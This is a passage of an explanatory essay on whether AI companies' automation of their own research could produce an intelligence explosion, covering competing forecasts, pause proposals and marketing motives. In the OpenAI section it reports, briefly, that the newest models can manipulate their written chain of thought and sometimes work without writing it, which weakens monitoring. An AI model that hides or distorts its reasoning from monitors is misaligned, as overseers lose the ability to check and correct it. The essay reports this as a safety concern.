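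Progress inside AI companies could also be very fast while its effects on the wider world are slow. Anthropic accepts this even for its most extreme scenario, noting that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how long the wider effects would take to follow, partly because AI may need a lot of data from each new field before it can do useful work there.

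### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants kept talking past one another because they had different models of automation in mind. They describe four:

- **Explosion.** AI does an ever larger share of research, and its boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to a thousandfold. Progress is so fast that bottlenecks don't last.
- **Fizzle.** Automation rises in the same way, but research yields too little for the gains to compound, and capabilities level off fairly early.
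- **Amdahl's law.** AI takes over coding and experiments but can't create new research programmes or run data centres, so these tasks limit the pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over some tasks, further progress turns out to need new kinds of human work. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast is an example of the explosion model, while Narayanan's human bottleneck is closest to the expanding pie model. All four models predict the greater automation and modest increase in speed that companies have reported so far, so these reports don't show which model is right. The models' predictions differ only later, when the gains either compound or run into an obstacle.

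Each camp can also explain away results that seem to favour the other. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, the fast camp sees momentum, but the slow camp can reply that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

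The reaction to METR's report suggests that this is a little too pessimistic. One estimate led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward substantially, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own staff hadn't expected so much acceleration either. But Lifland and colleagues already believed that research gains would compound, so the report changed their dates, not their model. It would be more impressive if new data persuaded someone to change camps.

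Some of the indicators Toner and colleagues propose could help with that. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, the expanding pie becomes more likely. If companies give more of their compute to experiments designed by AI, they presumably trust its research taste. A company that laid off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists would show which work it expects to automate. The hardest tasks, such as setting research direction, are the most informative, but AI may show little progress on them until shortly before full automation.

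There is also a little evidence from researchers inside the companies. METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees during its 11-week assessment and reviewed staff surveys. The CSET workshop included people from frontier companies, but it was a closed discussion among invited experts, so it can't show how common each view is. Researchers at these companies know things that outsiders don't, but people who expect rapid AI progress may be more likely to work there.

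Despite their differences, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing for it. Toner and colleagues recommend better access to information about automation inside companies, which currently choose what to release. Ball is unsure how much automation will matter, but he also argues for a policy to make it more visible. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

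### Company goals and calls to slow down

In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Kahn explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that this system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than the September 2026 "research intern". Lifland and colleagues forecast an earlier date for a more capable system, a superhuman researcher. Google's published aims are less specific. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios that the company was exploring whether models can keep learning after training (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026).

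OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September 2026 essay, "An Alien Mind", that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to Kahn, Pachocki is particularly worried about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a company checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The newest models can manipulate this text, and they sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress. A company could ignore this limit, unlike a shortage of compute or data.

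Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants the companies' own safety policies to become mandatory, with outside enforcement. But he also writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defensive systems. Kahn calls this circular. Companies could reconcile the two positions by training more capable models only as fast as defence required, but without a rule for how fast that is, almost any pace could count as defensive.

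Brinsa reports that Amodei made a similar appeal in September, calling on the industry to slow down and naming AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern. Anthropic had already written that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require several well-funded companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would mostly change which company is in the lead.

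Lifland and colleagues think the situation is too urgent to wait for ideal conditions. They want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, preferably across the whole industry and then under an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Narayanan would regulate the closed loop with a rule against removing people from the process. He thinks this would target the danger better than limits on compute, because the human bottleneck helps people stay in control. Such a rule could appeal to both camps, since it would put little burden on companies unless AI could do the work without people, which is when the restriction would matter.

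### Are the warnings marketing?

A warning that a product may soon improve itself beyond human control is also a claim to investors that the product is extremely powerful. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in the week of Anthropic's planned stock market debut, Salvaggio (2026) discusses METR's findings alongside the company's target valuation of $1.4 trillion. He calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. He also notes METR's close ties to the industry and says that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, though METR takes no payment for evaluations. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) notes that companies that warn about self-improving AI are also working to build it.

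Some evidence suggests that the claims are not only marketing. Toner and colleagues report that private conversations, including some at the workshop, confirmed heavy use of AI in research. In August, Anthropic also gave the public a less dramatic account of its speed-up than the one in its private report, whereas a company that only wanted to impress investors would do the opposite. Journalists can also exaggerate what a company has claimed. Kahn writes at the start of his article that OpenAI's agents produce three days of "research output" for every human workday, but OpenAI had claimed only that they ran for that many hours.

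The companies' proposals are easier to judge by how much they would restrict the companies than by the motives behind them. Anthropic's offer to pause if others do doesn't restrict it until someone can verify a pause, and the company says the world doesn't have the decades that earlier arms control systems took to build. Pachocki's proposal for mandatory rules is more credible because the rules would restrict OpenAI as well as its competitors, although OpenAI has kept its target of March 2028.
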